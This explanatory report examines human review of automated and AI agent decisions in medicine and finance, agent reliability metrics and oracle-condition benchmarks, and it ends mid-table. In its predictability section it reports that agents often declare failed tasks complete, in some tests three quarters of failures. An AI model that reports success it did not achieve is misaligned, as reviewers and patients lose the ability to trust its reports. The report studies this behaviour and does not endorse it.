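# Human checking of automated decisions in medicine and finance, and how far more reliable agents reduce the need for it

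## Automated decisions in medicine and finance, and the ways people check them

In human checking of automated decisions, a person reviews what a computer system has decided or proposes to do, and can approve, change or reject it. Engineers also call this human-in-the-loop verification when the review happens before the output takes effect. For example, a hospital pharmacist checks a computer-generated order, or a bank clerk checks and releases a payment that software has prepared.

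For decades, software in medicine and finance mostly advised people, who then acted. These roles have begun to reverse. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems that act for their users and can call on people for help. AI in general is fast becoming a structural part of finance, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). But self-directed payment systems are at an early stage, and people typically still review and finalise a purchase, according to *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), a note for the International Monetary Fund.

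### What an agent is

An agent is an AI system that works through several steps and uses tools, such as searching records or placing orders, to complete a task. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (IMDA, 2026), the Singapore government's guidance for companies that deploy agents, says that there is no consensus definition, but that most agents plan, decide and act with some independence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) adds that agents work in a loop, in which they act, observe the effect and adapt what they do next. The agents it describes combine a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text, with ordinary code that runs it. The code passes the model's requests to outside tools, returns the results and repeats the cycle until the task is complete.

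Payments show how agents differ from earlier automation. In the 1980s, as Davidovic and Tourpe recount, American Express automated parts of credit authorisation with a program of static "if–then" rules. Somebody had to write every rule, and fraudsters changed their methods faster than staff could update the list. In the 1990s payment companies turned to scoring models such as Falcon Fraud Manager, which learned patterns from transaction data and estimated how likely a new payment was to be fraudulent. A person or another rule still had to act on the score. An agent can take the action itself, for example by detecting that a delivery has arrived at a warehouse, finding the matching bill and starting the payment.

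A prescription renewal has more steps. Utah is letting the company Doctronic try out an agent that handles renewals, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the procedure. The patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or pill bottle. The system reads the drug and dose from the picture, then checks Surescripts, an electronic prescription network, for a more recent prescription. It asks the patient what the drug is for and whether it works, and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. It then compares the answers with clinical guidelines and either sends the renewal to the pharmacy or passes the case to a physician. Fixed rules still bar the agent from renewing controlled substances, starting a new drug or altering a treatment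 plan.

An error at any of these steps can carry through to later ones. If the system misreads the dose on the photograph, every later check may be done correctly but on the wrong dose. Unlike rules, language models can also give different answers to the same request, because they sample each piece of text from a range of probable continuations. Davidovic and Tourpe note that financial firms typically set this variability very low, which makes the output more predictable but does not guarantee that it will repeat.

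### What makes a decision high-stakes

A decision is high-stakes when getting it wrong can cause a large loss, when nobody can undo it, or when the loss falls on someone who had no part in making the decision.

The size of the possible loss depends more on the case than on the kind of task. Doctronic's proposal, attached to the Utah agreement, describes routine refills as a lower-risk encounter, which is reasonable for a stable patient on a familiar tablet. But the same renewal could seriously injure a patient whose kidneys have begun to fail since the last blood test. Wrongly refusing a refill is also risky, because the patient may go without medicine. The proposal cites estimates that Americans' failure to take medicines as prescribed costs $100 billion to $300 billion a year in direct health spending, though refill problems account for only part of that.

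Settlement systems make a completed payment legally final, and Davidovic and Tourpe say the main danger is letting adaptive systems make these irreversible payments without proper controls. A wrong prescription renewal can be corrected for longer, because a pharmacist can stop it before the patient takes the first pill.

A patient harmed by the Utah system keeps every legal remedy against Doctronic, which must also protect the state from claims. But compensation comes after the injury, and the party that saves money by checking less is often not the one harmed by an unchecked error.

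Designers can reduce the potential harm from an agent's mistakes without adding a reviewer. IMDA distinguishes an agent's autonomy (how far it chooses its own course) from its action-space (what its tools and permissions let it do). An agent that can read a customer database but not change it can do only limited damage, however autonomous it is.

### The forms of human check

The strictest form of human checking requires a person to approve each action before it takes effect. Under the Utah Department of Commerce agreement, a physician reviews every prescription renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. Many organisations lack the resources to do this for every action, so they reserve it for critical ones, such as payments above a set amount.

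In an independent second reading, a second person works through the same material without knowing the first answer, and the two results are then compared. This guards against the risk that a reviewer who starts from a proposed answer will accept it without enough scrutiny. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's proposal despite contrary evidence "automation bias". However, repeating the whole task uses up most of the labour that automation was supposed to save.

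Under escalation, the system decides when to hand a case to a person. The Utah agent must do so when a case is too complex, when information conflicts, or when the patient's condition suggests a complication from the drug. Physicians then see far fewer cases, but only those the system identifies as doubtful. This can lead to what Kiyani and colleagues call "missed support", where the agent acts alone although help would have materially improved its output. In their example, an agent confidently classifies a patient with Alzheimer's disease as healthy and consults nobody. Utah's procedure partly remedies this by letting patients ask for a physician at any point and pharmacists send any renewal to one, whether or not the system identifies the case as doubtful.

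Retrospective review takes place after a decision has taken effect, and may cover every case or a sample. Under Utah's plan, physicians retrospectively review all renewals for the next 1,000 patients, then 5–10% of renewals each month. Such review protects later patients better than the patient whose case is reviewed. Sampling is also a slow way to find rare errors. If an agent handles 5,000 renewals a month and gets one in 500 wrong, it makes ten errors a month. A random 10% sample will contain one of them on average, and the reviewer still has to recognise it.

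People can stop the whole system as well as check single cases. Either the state office or Doctronic can end the Utah agreement at any time and for any reason. The company must report each month how many renewals its system accepted and denied, how often physicians agreed, and what users complained about, so that officials can tell when something has gone wrong and decide whether to end the agreement.

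IMDA divides human involvement into four levels. At the first, the agent proposes and a person approves every action. At the second, the two work together, and the person approves significant steps. At the third, the person approves only critical steps or intervenes when something fails. At the fourth, the person only observes, perhaps auditing the work later. The debate over checking is largely about how little human involvement an organisation may allow, and for which decisions.

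### Two older practices

Medicine and banking used these checks on people long before they used agents. In radiology, two radiologists examine the same images, a practice called double reading. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018) traces the concern behind it to the late 1940s, when researchers evaluating mass chest X-rays for tuberculosis compared four kinds of film and paper image. They found that the readers differed from one another more than the image types did, and recommended that at least two people read every film independently. Later figures support the concern. Leonard Berlin, cited in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, puts radiologists' average day-to-day error rate at 3–5%. At 4%, the world's roughly one billion yearly radiology examinations would contain about 40 million errors.

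Breast screening in Europe still relies on this method, with two readers as standard and a third to settle disagreements, while single reading is the norm in the United States, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018) measured what the second reader adds. Two radiologists read each of 99,013 Dutch mammograms without seeing the other's opinion. If either found one suspicious, the woman came back for further tests.

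| | First reader | Added by the second reader |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 2,928 | 612 |
| Cancers found | 616 | 82 |
| False alarms | 2,312 | 530 |

The second reader therefore contributed about 12% of the cancers that the radiologists found, along with roughly six false alarms for each. Some of those 82 cancers were small and slow-growing and might never have harmed the patient. Another 162 cancers were found between screening rounds despite both readings. Coolen and colleagues also warn that the first readers knew a second reader would follow and might have read differently otherwise.

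Outside screening, the case for double reading is weaker. Geijer and Geijer reviewed 46 studies, in which discrepancy rates between readings ranged from 0.4% to 22%, and concluded that hospitals might do better to reserve systematic double reading for selected high-risk examinations. This is selective review, in which only some cases go to a second person, though their proposal did not involve AI.

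In banks, one employee, the "maker", enters a transaction and another, the "checker", approves it. Kayhan (2024), a fraud-risk executive at Citi, justifies the rule by saying that everybody makes a mistake sooner or later. International standards for bank supervisors, published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), call the wider idea the "four-eyes principle" and include under it double signatures and the separation of duties. Unlike a radiologist's second reader, who is there in case the first one missed something, a bank's checker is also there in case the maker is dishonest. The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision warned in its *Framework for the Evaluation of Internal Control Systems* (1998), a consultation draft written after several large banking losses, that an employee who controls both the trading desk and its records can conceal losses or take money. For the same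 reason, the person who approves a payment should not be the one who makes it.

### The argument for checking less, and the rival view

All of this costs skilled time, and an agent that rarely errs makes the time look wasted. The argument for cutting it back has four steps:

1. Human checks exist to catch errors.
2. More reliable agents make fewer errors.
3. The errors that remain are few enough, or mild enough, to accept.
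4. So checking can shrink.

Utah's plan follows this reasoning, moving from approval of every renewal to checks of a small monthly sample as cases accumulate. Doctronic supports the plan with a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, which the company's two founders co-wrote. The agent's treatment plan aligned with the clinician's in 99.2% of visits, and its leading diagnosis matched in 81%. These figures are encouraging, but they measure agreement with a clinician, who may also be wrong, and they come from urgent care, not renewals.

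The first premise is incomplete for banks, given what their checkers are for. The second is close to true by definition, although reliability includes consistency, robustness, predictability and safety as well as average accuracy. The argument depends mostly on the third, in which "few" and "mild" are separate conditions. The expected loss per decision is the error rate multiplied by the average cost of an error. An agent that makes one $50 error in every 100 decisions loses 50 cents per decision. An agent that makes one $20,000 error in every 10,000 decisions loses $2. The second agent errs a hundredth as often but, left unchecked, loses four times as much per decision. Even if the expected loss is small, the conclusion also depends on how many of the remaining errors a reviewer would catch, which the premises leave out.

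People who want to keep the checks reject the third premise. They argue that the easy mistakes disappear first, leaving errors concentrated in unusual patients and odd transactions, where a wrong answer looks plausible and the system doesn't escalate it. They consider these the errors that matter and want a person to keep looking for them. Davidovic and Tourpe give this view some support. They write that newer language models produce fewer hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements, but that the risk remains a key concern in payments. The dispute has also reached regulators. In April 2026 Utah's medical licensing board called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic trial, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Eleven of the board's 14 members had signed its letter, according to the state's reply, the Utah Department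 of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026).

Automation bias complicates both positions. IMDA considers it a bigger concern as agents become more capable, but accepts that continuously overseeing everything agents do is impractical at scale. It advises companies to keep human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions and to audit the reviewers themselves, for instance by tracking how often they override the agent and how quickly they respond. Someone who wants fewer checks can instead argue from the same bias that a reviewer who approves everything adds delay and very little protection.

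## What it means for an agent to be reliable

Engineers who measure reliability separate it from accuracy, the share of tasks a system gets right. By their measures, an agent can become more reliable while making just as many errors, for example by failing on the same cases every time instead of on different ones. The argument for checking less, however, depends on more reliable agents making fewer errors.

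*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton University study, applies this distinction to agents. In classical engineering, reliability is the probability that a system will do its job without failure for a given period under given conditions. The researchers think nobody can yet calculate this probability for an agent, because people can ask an agent for almost anything, the software around it keeps changing, and reaching the right result by an unsafe route may or may not count as failure. They instead measure consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, four properties that recur in the safety standards for aircraft, nuclear plants and railways. *New Paper*, an essay about the study by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, distinguishes reliability, which concerns the nature of failures, from accuracy, which concerns their rate.

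### Consistency

A consistent agent gives the same result when it repeats a task under the same conditions. If a lender's agent approves an application on Monday and rejects an identical one on Tuesday, one of the decisions is wrong, and which one the applicant gets depends on chance.

To measure this, researchers run each task several times and record p, the share of runs that succeed. The outcome-consistency score is then:

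outcome consistency = the average, over all tasks, of (2p − 1)²

The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, which is p(1 − p) and peaks at 0.25 when p is one half. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)². A task therefore scores 1 if all runs succeed or all fail, and 0 if the runs split evenly.

Suppose two agents each get 90% of prescription renewals right. The "steady" agent always fails on the same 10% of cases, while the "erratic" agent has a 10% chance of failing on any case, independently each time.

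| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| p for each case | 1 for 90% of cases, 0 for the rest | 0.9 for every case |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.8² = 0.64 |
| Cases that succeed five times out of five | 90% | 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% |
| Cases where two runs disagree | None | 18% |

Over five monthly renewals, the erratic agent would make no mistakes for about 59% of patients. The steady agent would make none for 90% of patients but would get every renewal wrong for the other 10%.

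A reviewer would have to handle the two agents differently. If the steady agent's failures share a visible feature, such as a drug that comes in two strengths, the reviewer can take over those cases and leave the rest to the agent. Until someone spots the pattern, the same patients come to harm each month, and running the agent again won't reveal the errors, because the agent repeats them. The erratic agent's errors have no pattern, so any case may need checking, but a second run would expose nine in ten of them because the two answers would differ.

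That last figure depends on the errors being independent, and they often aren't. The data vendor Toloka, in its blog post *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, looked at tasks that GPT and Claude models sometimes pass and sometimes fail. In about 74% of cases, every failed run missed the same field in the same way. When errors repeat like this, agreement between two runs is weaker evidence that both are right.

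The same multiplication applies to the steps inside one task. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) gives the example of a task with ten steps that must all succeed, each of which does so 95% of the time. If the steps fail independently, the task succeeds only about 60% of the time.

Rabanser and colleagues also measure whether an agent takes similar actions on each run, takes them in the same order, and uses similar amounts of time and money. An auditor will find it harder to reconstruct how an agent reached a lending decision if the steps change every time, even when the decision does not.

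An agent can score high on consistency and still fail most of its tasks. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public dashboard, the least accurate agent succeeds on 16.7% of tasks and scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, while another agent succeeds on 66.5% and scores only 0.69.

### Robustness

A robust agent keeps working when conditions change in ways that should not matter. If a hospital's laboratory system times out during a prescription renewal, a robust agent tries again or reports that the test result is missing. A fragile one may treat the missing result as normal and renew the drug.

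The study tests three kinds of disturbance. Tools may fail, as in the laboratory example. Data may arrive in a new format, for instance when a bank changes how its database stores dates. Users may also phrase a request differently, asking to "stop my monthly transfer" instead of to "cancel my standing order". For each kind, the score is the agent's accuracy under the disturbance divided by its ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.9.

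Because the robustness score is a ratio, a mediocre agent can get a very high one. One agent on the dashboard succeeds on only 50.3% of tasks but scores 0.99 for robustness.

### Predictability

An agent is predictable if the confidence it reports is a good guide to whether it has succeeded. Suppose an agent reports 95% confidence in its dose for a healthy patient and the same confidence in its dose for a patient with failing kidneys. If the second dose is wrong, the pharmacist has no warning to check it more closely.

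This property has two parts, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely an agent's reported confidence matches its success rate. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. To score calibration, researchers group tasks by reported confidence and find the gap between average confidence and actual success rate in each group. They then average the gaps, weighted by group size, and subtract the result from 1.

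Discrimination is how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures. Researchers pair every successful task with every failed one, and the score is the share of pairs in which the agent was more confident about the successful task. Guessing gives a score of about 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

An agent's confidence can be well calibrated without helping to identify its errors, and it can identify errors while being poorly calibrated. If an insurer's agent settles 90 of 100 claims correctly and reports 90% confidence on every claim, its calibration is perfect, but its confidence gives no clue to which ten are wrong. If it instead reports 70% on every correct claim and 60% on every wrong one, its calibration is poor, since 70% is far too low for claims that were all settled correctly, but its ten least confident answers are the ten errors. An insurer that used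 confidence to choose claims for review would want the second pattern.

The study's overall predictability score does not reliably favour that pattern. The score is 1 minus the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between confidence and result (1 for success, 0 for failure). An agent that is right on 90% of claims scores 0.91 if it reports 90% confidence on every claim, but only 0.88 if it reports 70% on the correct claims and 60% on the wrong ones, even though the second method identifies every error. Anyone who needs warnings about individual cases should therefore look at discrimination separately.

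An agent's calibration score can also rise without any change in the confidence it reports. An agent that always reports 90% confidence has a calibration score of 0.70 when it succeeds on 60% of tasks. If its accuracy rises to 80%, the score rises to 0.90. The agent fails less often, but its reported confidence still doesn't distinguish failures from successes.

Agents also often report success on tasks they have failed. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of agents that do scientific work, describes a test of ten models in one harness (the code around the model). Three quarters of the failed runs ended with a message that the work was complete. Toloka's figures are lower, at 28% to 45% of failures for models outside the GPT family, but still high enough that a clerk should not take "done" as evidence that the task succeeded.

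### Safety

Rabanser and colleagues use "safety" narrowly, to mean how often an agent breaks a rule it was given and how serious the breach is. A bank's agent that skips an identity check breaks a rule even if the caller turns out to be the real customer, and a fraudster could use the same gap. In a hospital, filing a letter under the wrong date and ordering a second blood thinner are both errors, but only the blood thinner is likely to endanger the patient.

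The compliance score is the share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule. The researchers weight each task that involves a breach by the severity of its worst one, using 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a breach and their average severity. If 4% of tasks involve a breach and the average severity is 0.5, the safety score is 0.98.

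These weights understate large differences in loss. A high-severity breach counts four times as much as a low-severity one, but a $20,000 payment error costs 400 times as much as a $50 one. A safety score close to 1 is therefore a poor guide to expected loss, and a bank would need to use its own loss amounts in the calculation.

The study's overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers left safety out because averaging would hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% could still get a good average.

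### What the Princeton study found

The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, work with files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up records, and changes bookings or issues refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found faults in the other 24, such as wrong answer keys.

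They ran each task five times. Where the settings allowed, they turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' output. Results still varied, partly because busy servers can do the same calculation in slightly different ways. They reworded each task five times, adding typos and abbreviations like those of real users. They also made tools fail and changed data formats. After each task they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They then used a language model, GPT-4o, to judge from the records whether the agent had broken any rules.

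Overall reliability improved only a little in 24 months, while accuracy rose steadily. The reliability gains were moderate in customer service and barely noticeable on GAIA. Consistency was weak throughout, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action on each run but in a different order.

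Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination stagnated or fell on GAIA. The paper reports that discrimination generally improved in customer service, but an appendix caption says that most models' confidence there carried no information about whether they were right. Some agents do better, such as the one ranked first on Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, which scored 0.97 for calibration and 0.80 for discrimination.

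Most agents coped well with tool failures and changed formats, but rewording lowered the accuracy of several, mainly on GAIA. The tool-failure test was mild, however. According to the procedure in the paper, one call in five has a fault, but the test program then retries up to three times, with a better chance of success each time, so only about 2% of calls would end in failure.

The newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones, and serious breaches were rare. In customer service, wrong charges and refunds remained the most common breach for every model. This finding is the most relevant to banking, and an ordinary program could often catch such errors by recalculating the amount.

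Two OpenAI models released about four months apart show how unevenly the measures can move. These are their customer-service results, from Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*:

| | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Calibration | 0.73 | 0.89 |
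| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Tasks with no rule broken | 94.9% | 93.6% |

Accuracy rose by 19 points, but consistency hardly changed. Calibration improved almost as much as it would have if the agent had always reported 90% confidence and only its accuracy had risen. Discrimination also improved, which higher accuracy alone would not explain. Compliance fell slightly.

The accuracy figures match 47 and 62 successes in 78 attempts, which would mean each task was run three times instead of the protocol's five. If so, GPT-5.2 gave the same result every time on 20 of the 26 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 21, while the number of tasks that always failed fell from seven or eight to two or three. Toloka found nearly the opposite in its own tests. Upgrades mainly fixed tasks with mixed results, and 93% to 99% of the tasks that a model had always failed still failed afterward. The airline test is too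 small to show which pattern is general, but if Toloka's is, better models will still make errors that a second run cannot expose.

The same model can also be more consistent on some kinds of work than on others. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives it a consistency score of 0.84 in customer service and 0.61 on GAIA. A prescription renewal, with its fixed steps, probably resembles the customer service tasks more than GAIA, while piecing together a patient's history from scattered records is closer to GAIA.

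Princeton's dashboard reports that the models it added in 2026 follow the earlier trend, with a clear jump in accuracy and a smaller one in reliability. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. But in late November 2026 the dashboard listed no model released after May, so it had no scores for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4. The dashboard also explains a correction to the preprint's formula, which gave a consistency score of zero to any task without a unanimous result. Consistency figures quoted from early versions of the study are therefore too low.

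The evidence has other limits for hospitals and banks. Neither benchmark covers medicine or banking, and the airline test has only 26 tasks, so a single task changes accuracy by almost four percentage points. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-4o's judgments about broken rules may be wrong. They also did not test people with the same repeated runs, so the study cannot show whether agents are less consistent than the staff they would replace. Radiologists also disagree with one another, often enough that hospitals introduced double reading.

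The researchers also tried only one agent design on each benchmark, and design can affect scores a great deal. Dastidar, evaluating his own company's product, reports 91.25% on a spreadsheet test where the underlying model alone had scored 80.25%. Most of the 11-point gain came from the instructions, tools and smaller models around the main one. An automatic check that recalculated the spreadsheet and compared the results added 1.5 points. The size of the gain is uncertain because the score for the model alone came from a public leaderboard, not a rerun under the same conditions. Still, a careful company could probably build a more reliable agent than the ones the Princeton researchers tested.

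### Whether enough capability makes the measure redundant

One could object that reliability needs no separate measure, because a capable enough agent will also be reliable. An agent that is always right is perfectly consistent and can truthfully report full confidence every time. Even below perfect accuracy, a highly accurate agent must be fairly consistent. An agent with accuracy a has an outcome consistency of at least (2a − 1)², which is only 0.04 at 60% accuracy but 0.92 at 98%.

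Rabanser and colleagues accept the objection for a perfect agent but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic work. At the same accuracy, one agent may fail on a fixed group of tasks that its owner can identify and stop assigning to it, while another fails unpredictably. Newer results support the claim that agents are far from perfect for some kinds of work but not for others. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a score of 98% for GPT-6 Astra on very hard mathematics problems. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a test of 122 long professional tasks, the best agent, running on Gemini 4 Carbon, passed 45.9%.

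The dashboard's figures support the objection more than the researchers do. Across the 15 agents, accuracy and overall reliability have a correlation of about 0.92, where the maximum is 1. Much of this correlation comes from calibration, which tends to improve automatically as an overconfident agent gets more tasks right. Accuracy correlates much less with outcome consistency (about 0.4) and discrimination (about 0.5). The most accurate agent on the dashboard, at 80%, has a discrimination score of 0.54, so its confidence is barely better than chance at separating its successes from its failures. Someone deciding which of its decisions to check can't use its accuracy in place of its discrimination score.

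How small the gains look also depends partly on the scale. Overall reliability runs from 0.69 for the lowest-scoring agent to 0.87 for the highest, a much narrower range than accuracy covers. The highest-scoring agent's shortfall from full reliability is 58% smaller than the lowest-scoring agent's, while the most accurate agent's error rate is 76% lower than the least accurate agent's. Reliability still lags, but by less than it appears to from the raw scores. In their essay, Rabanser and colleagues concede that reliability can improve more slowly than accuracy and still improve quickly, and that a straight-line projection would bring agents to full reliability in three years. They doubt the projection because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before.

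They also say that an agent doing high-stakes work that nobody checks would have to be between 99.9% and 99.999% accurate before its reliability stopped mattering. For an agent that handles 5,000 prescription renewals a month, the lower figure would mean five errors a month and the higher one about one error in 20 months. Whether a hospital could accept five errors a month would depend on how serious they were, since a refill sent a day late would be a nuisance but a doubled dose of a blood thinner could kill a patient.

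## What a test with complete information measures

In an oracle condition, researchers give a system the information a task requires, but not the answer. They compare its score with the one it gets when it must find the information itself. Suppose an agent renews a prescription at a dangerous dose. It may never have opened the patient's latest kidney test, or it may have read the result and failed to lower the dose. Both count as the same error in an accuracy figure. If the agent still gets the dose wrong when given the test result, a better search would not have helped.

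An agent can be much better at finding information than at using it. *Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents with near-perfect scores on LoCoMo, a test of recalling facts from long conversations, do poorly when they must act on what they learned earlier. In one of the paper's tasks, an agent must choose products that fit those bought in previous sessions, such as a stand for a television.

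The residual gap is the difference between a system's score in the oracle condition and a perfect score. A hospital deciding how much to check can use it as a rough estimate of the errors that would remain if the agent always found the right records.

### Where the errors come from

An agent may fail to find information, or it may find it and misuse it. In other cases the available facts do not determine the answer, so even a perfect reasoner would sometimes guess wrong.

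Suppose an insurer tests an agent on 100 claims. The agent settles 60 correctly when it searches the company's files by itself, and 80 when the testers give it the right policy clauses and records for each claim. The testers then review the 20 failures and find five in which the agent was right and the answer key was wrong.

| Part of the 40-point shortfall | Points | How the testers get the figure |
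|---|---|---|
| Information not found | 20 | 80 − 60 |
| Wrong answer keys | 5 | Experts review the 20 failures |
| Information misused, or facts that do not settle the claim | 15 | 20 − 5 |

The residual gap is 20 points, but at most 15 of them are the agent's errors. The oracle condition cannot divide those 15 further, so an expert has to read each claim and judge whether the file contains enough information to decide it. If five of those claims depend on something no document records, such as whether a pipe was already leaking when the policy began, the agent misused its information in the other ten.

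Better search could fix up to 20 of the failures, and a better model might fix the ten that come from misuse. Neither would settle the five undetermined claims, nor would a reviewer who sees only the same file. The agent should escalate these claims instead of deciding them, because somebody has to obtain another fact, perhaps by phoning the claimant.

The available information often doesn't determine what a person will do. *BehaviorBench* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the past trades of users of a prediction market, where people bet on future events. The best model correctly predicted whether a user's next trade would be a purchase or a sale 75% of the time, compared with 53% without the history. The models may have misused some of the evidence, but a trader's past trades probably don't fully determine the next one.

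The subtraction in the insurance example is only approximate. If the agent would have both missed a document and misread it, the claim fails in both conditions and counts entirely towards the residual gap. Extra information can also make no difference because a later part of the system loses it. Alzahrani (2026), in *Verify Claims, Not Scores*, tested a simulated investment program, which contained no language model, by replacing its poor estimate of the market's state with the true one. The results did not detectably improve. However, the part of the program that generated possible future returns kept only 29% of the true difference between good markets and crises, so most of the better information never reached the investment decision. Alzahrani therefore treats such a result as leaving unresolved whether the poor estimates did harm.

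The value of information also depends on what the system is allowed to do with it. When Alzahrani's test policy could only switch between two fixed portfolios, perfect knowledge of the market added 0.07 to its Sharpe ratio (a measure of return relative to risk), with a margin of error of 0.08. With a separate portfolio for each state of the market, the gain was 0.28. Similarly, a prescription agent that can only renew or refuse will gain little from a kidney test showing that the patient needs a lower dose.

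### Four things called an oracle

Researchers use the word "oracle" for four different things, and scores from one cannot replace scores from another. The most common is the right evidence, meaning the documents or passages that contain the facts behind the answer. Another is the right memories, meaning facts from earlier dealings with a user, such as the account a customer always wants to pay from. Both fit this report's definition of the oracle condition.

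Some researchers add a scaffold of the required actions, which lists the tools the agent should use and their order. The scaffold does part of the agent's work as well as supplying facts. Finally, "oracle" can mean an ideal decision-maker that sees only what the agent sees. This kind of oracle gives the agent no help, and researchers judge the agent by comparing its result with the oracle's.

### Results with the right evidence

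*Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data* (Choubey, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduces HERB, a benchmark built from the records of an imaginary software company with 530 employees. The records contain 39,190 items, including chat messages, meeting transcripts and documents. The researchers designed the questions first and then generated records to support them, so they knew which records each answer needed.

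The test covered three settings and scored models out of 100. The scores average a grader's ratings with F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's answers that are correct with the share of all the correct answers that it gives.

| Model | Agent searches all records | Model receives everything about the product | Model receives only the relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.96 | 38.84 | 61.73 |
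| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 25.41 | 76.55 | 85.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 18.95 | 58.66 | 76.92 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 25.32 | 18.20 | 70.07 |

No model scored perfectly, even when given only the relevant evidence. Search was the larger problem for Gemini-2.5-Flash, whose score rose 60 points with that evidence and ended 14 short of perfect. GPT-4o gained only 29 points and was still 38 short. The middle column shows another difficulty, picking out the relevant records from a long input. Llama-3.1-405B scored 18 when it received everything about a product and 70 when the irrelevant material was removed. Comparing only the unaided and oracle scores would misclassify this difficulty as a failure to find information, although the model had already received it.

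Choubey and colleagues also read 50 of the questions on which Gemini-2.5-Flash scored zero despite having the evidence. The model reasoned wrongly on 32, used only part of the evidence on 16 and failed to answer two. A common mistake was to assume that employees who discussed an earlier version of a product had helped to make it. When asked which customer had the most active bugs, models counted bugs that had been reopened and left out those that nobody had fixed. A reviewer would have to work through the evidence again to catch these mistakes in how the models used it.

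The benchmark also has 699 questions that cannot be answered from the company's records. When agents searched the records, the one running on Gemini-2.5-Flash recognised 64% of these questions as unanswerable, and the one running on o4-mini recognised only 6%. If an agent answers anyway, the person relying on the answer may not realise that information was missing.

### Results with the right memories

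In *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents order deliveries, book travel and arrange local services for 56 simulated users. They must normally work out each user's preferences from past conversations and purchases. When given the true preferences, DeepSeek models succeeded on 52.7% of tasks, the highest figure reported, and Claude models on 51.2%. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model without this help, scored 50.3%, so knowing the exact preferences seems to have added little for the strongest models.

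Misuse of preferences explains only part of the remaining 47 points. Some tasks also require the agent to notice that it lacks a fact not included in the supplied preferences, and to ask the user for it or look it up. Without the preferences, Claude models averaged 27.4% on these tasks. Chance also affects the score. Over four unaided runs of each task, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at least once on 66% of tasks but every time on only 34%, so on about a third of tasks it succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

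*Mem2ActBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates the choice of an action from its details. Each of its 400 tasks gives an assistant a vague request, such as booking "that flight", and requires it to choose a software tool and fill in the settings from earlier conversations. In banking, the choice would be to make a payment, and the details would be the right amount and account.

| | No memories | Best ordinary search | Exactly the right memories |
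|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tool | 73.8% | 90.2% | 88.2% |
| Settings (F1 score out of 100) | 10.0 | 30.7 | 53.8 |

Compared with ordinary search, perfect memories did not improve models' choice of tool, but they raised the score for settings by 23 points. That score was still 46 points short of the maximum, a gap twice as large as the gain from perfect search. This suggests that search is not the main bottleneck, although Shen and colleagues conclude that it is. Models did worst on settings that the user had never specified, often inventing a plausible value when they should have used the tool's standard one.

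A benchmark from October 2026 gives a more favourable picture. Qin, Zhang and colleagues, in *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026), follow 20 fictional users through 25 sessions each. Some sessions ask a question about the user's past, some require the agent to operate an application, and others require it to produce a document or record. In one, a user wants to move a pending order from a personal card to whichever card suits her work. The agent has to remember what her work is, confirm that the order is still pending, look up her cards and change the payment. These are the shares of sessions that succeeded:

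| Task | Claude Code's built-in memory | Right memories supplied | Right memories and actions supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 15.71% | 99.29% | 100% |
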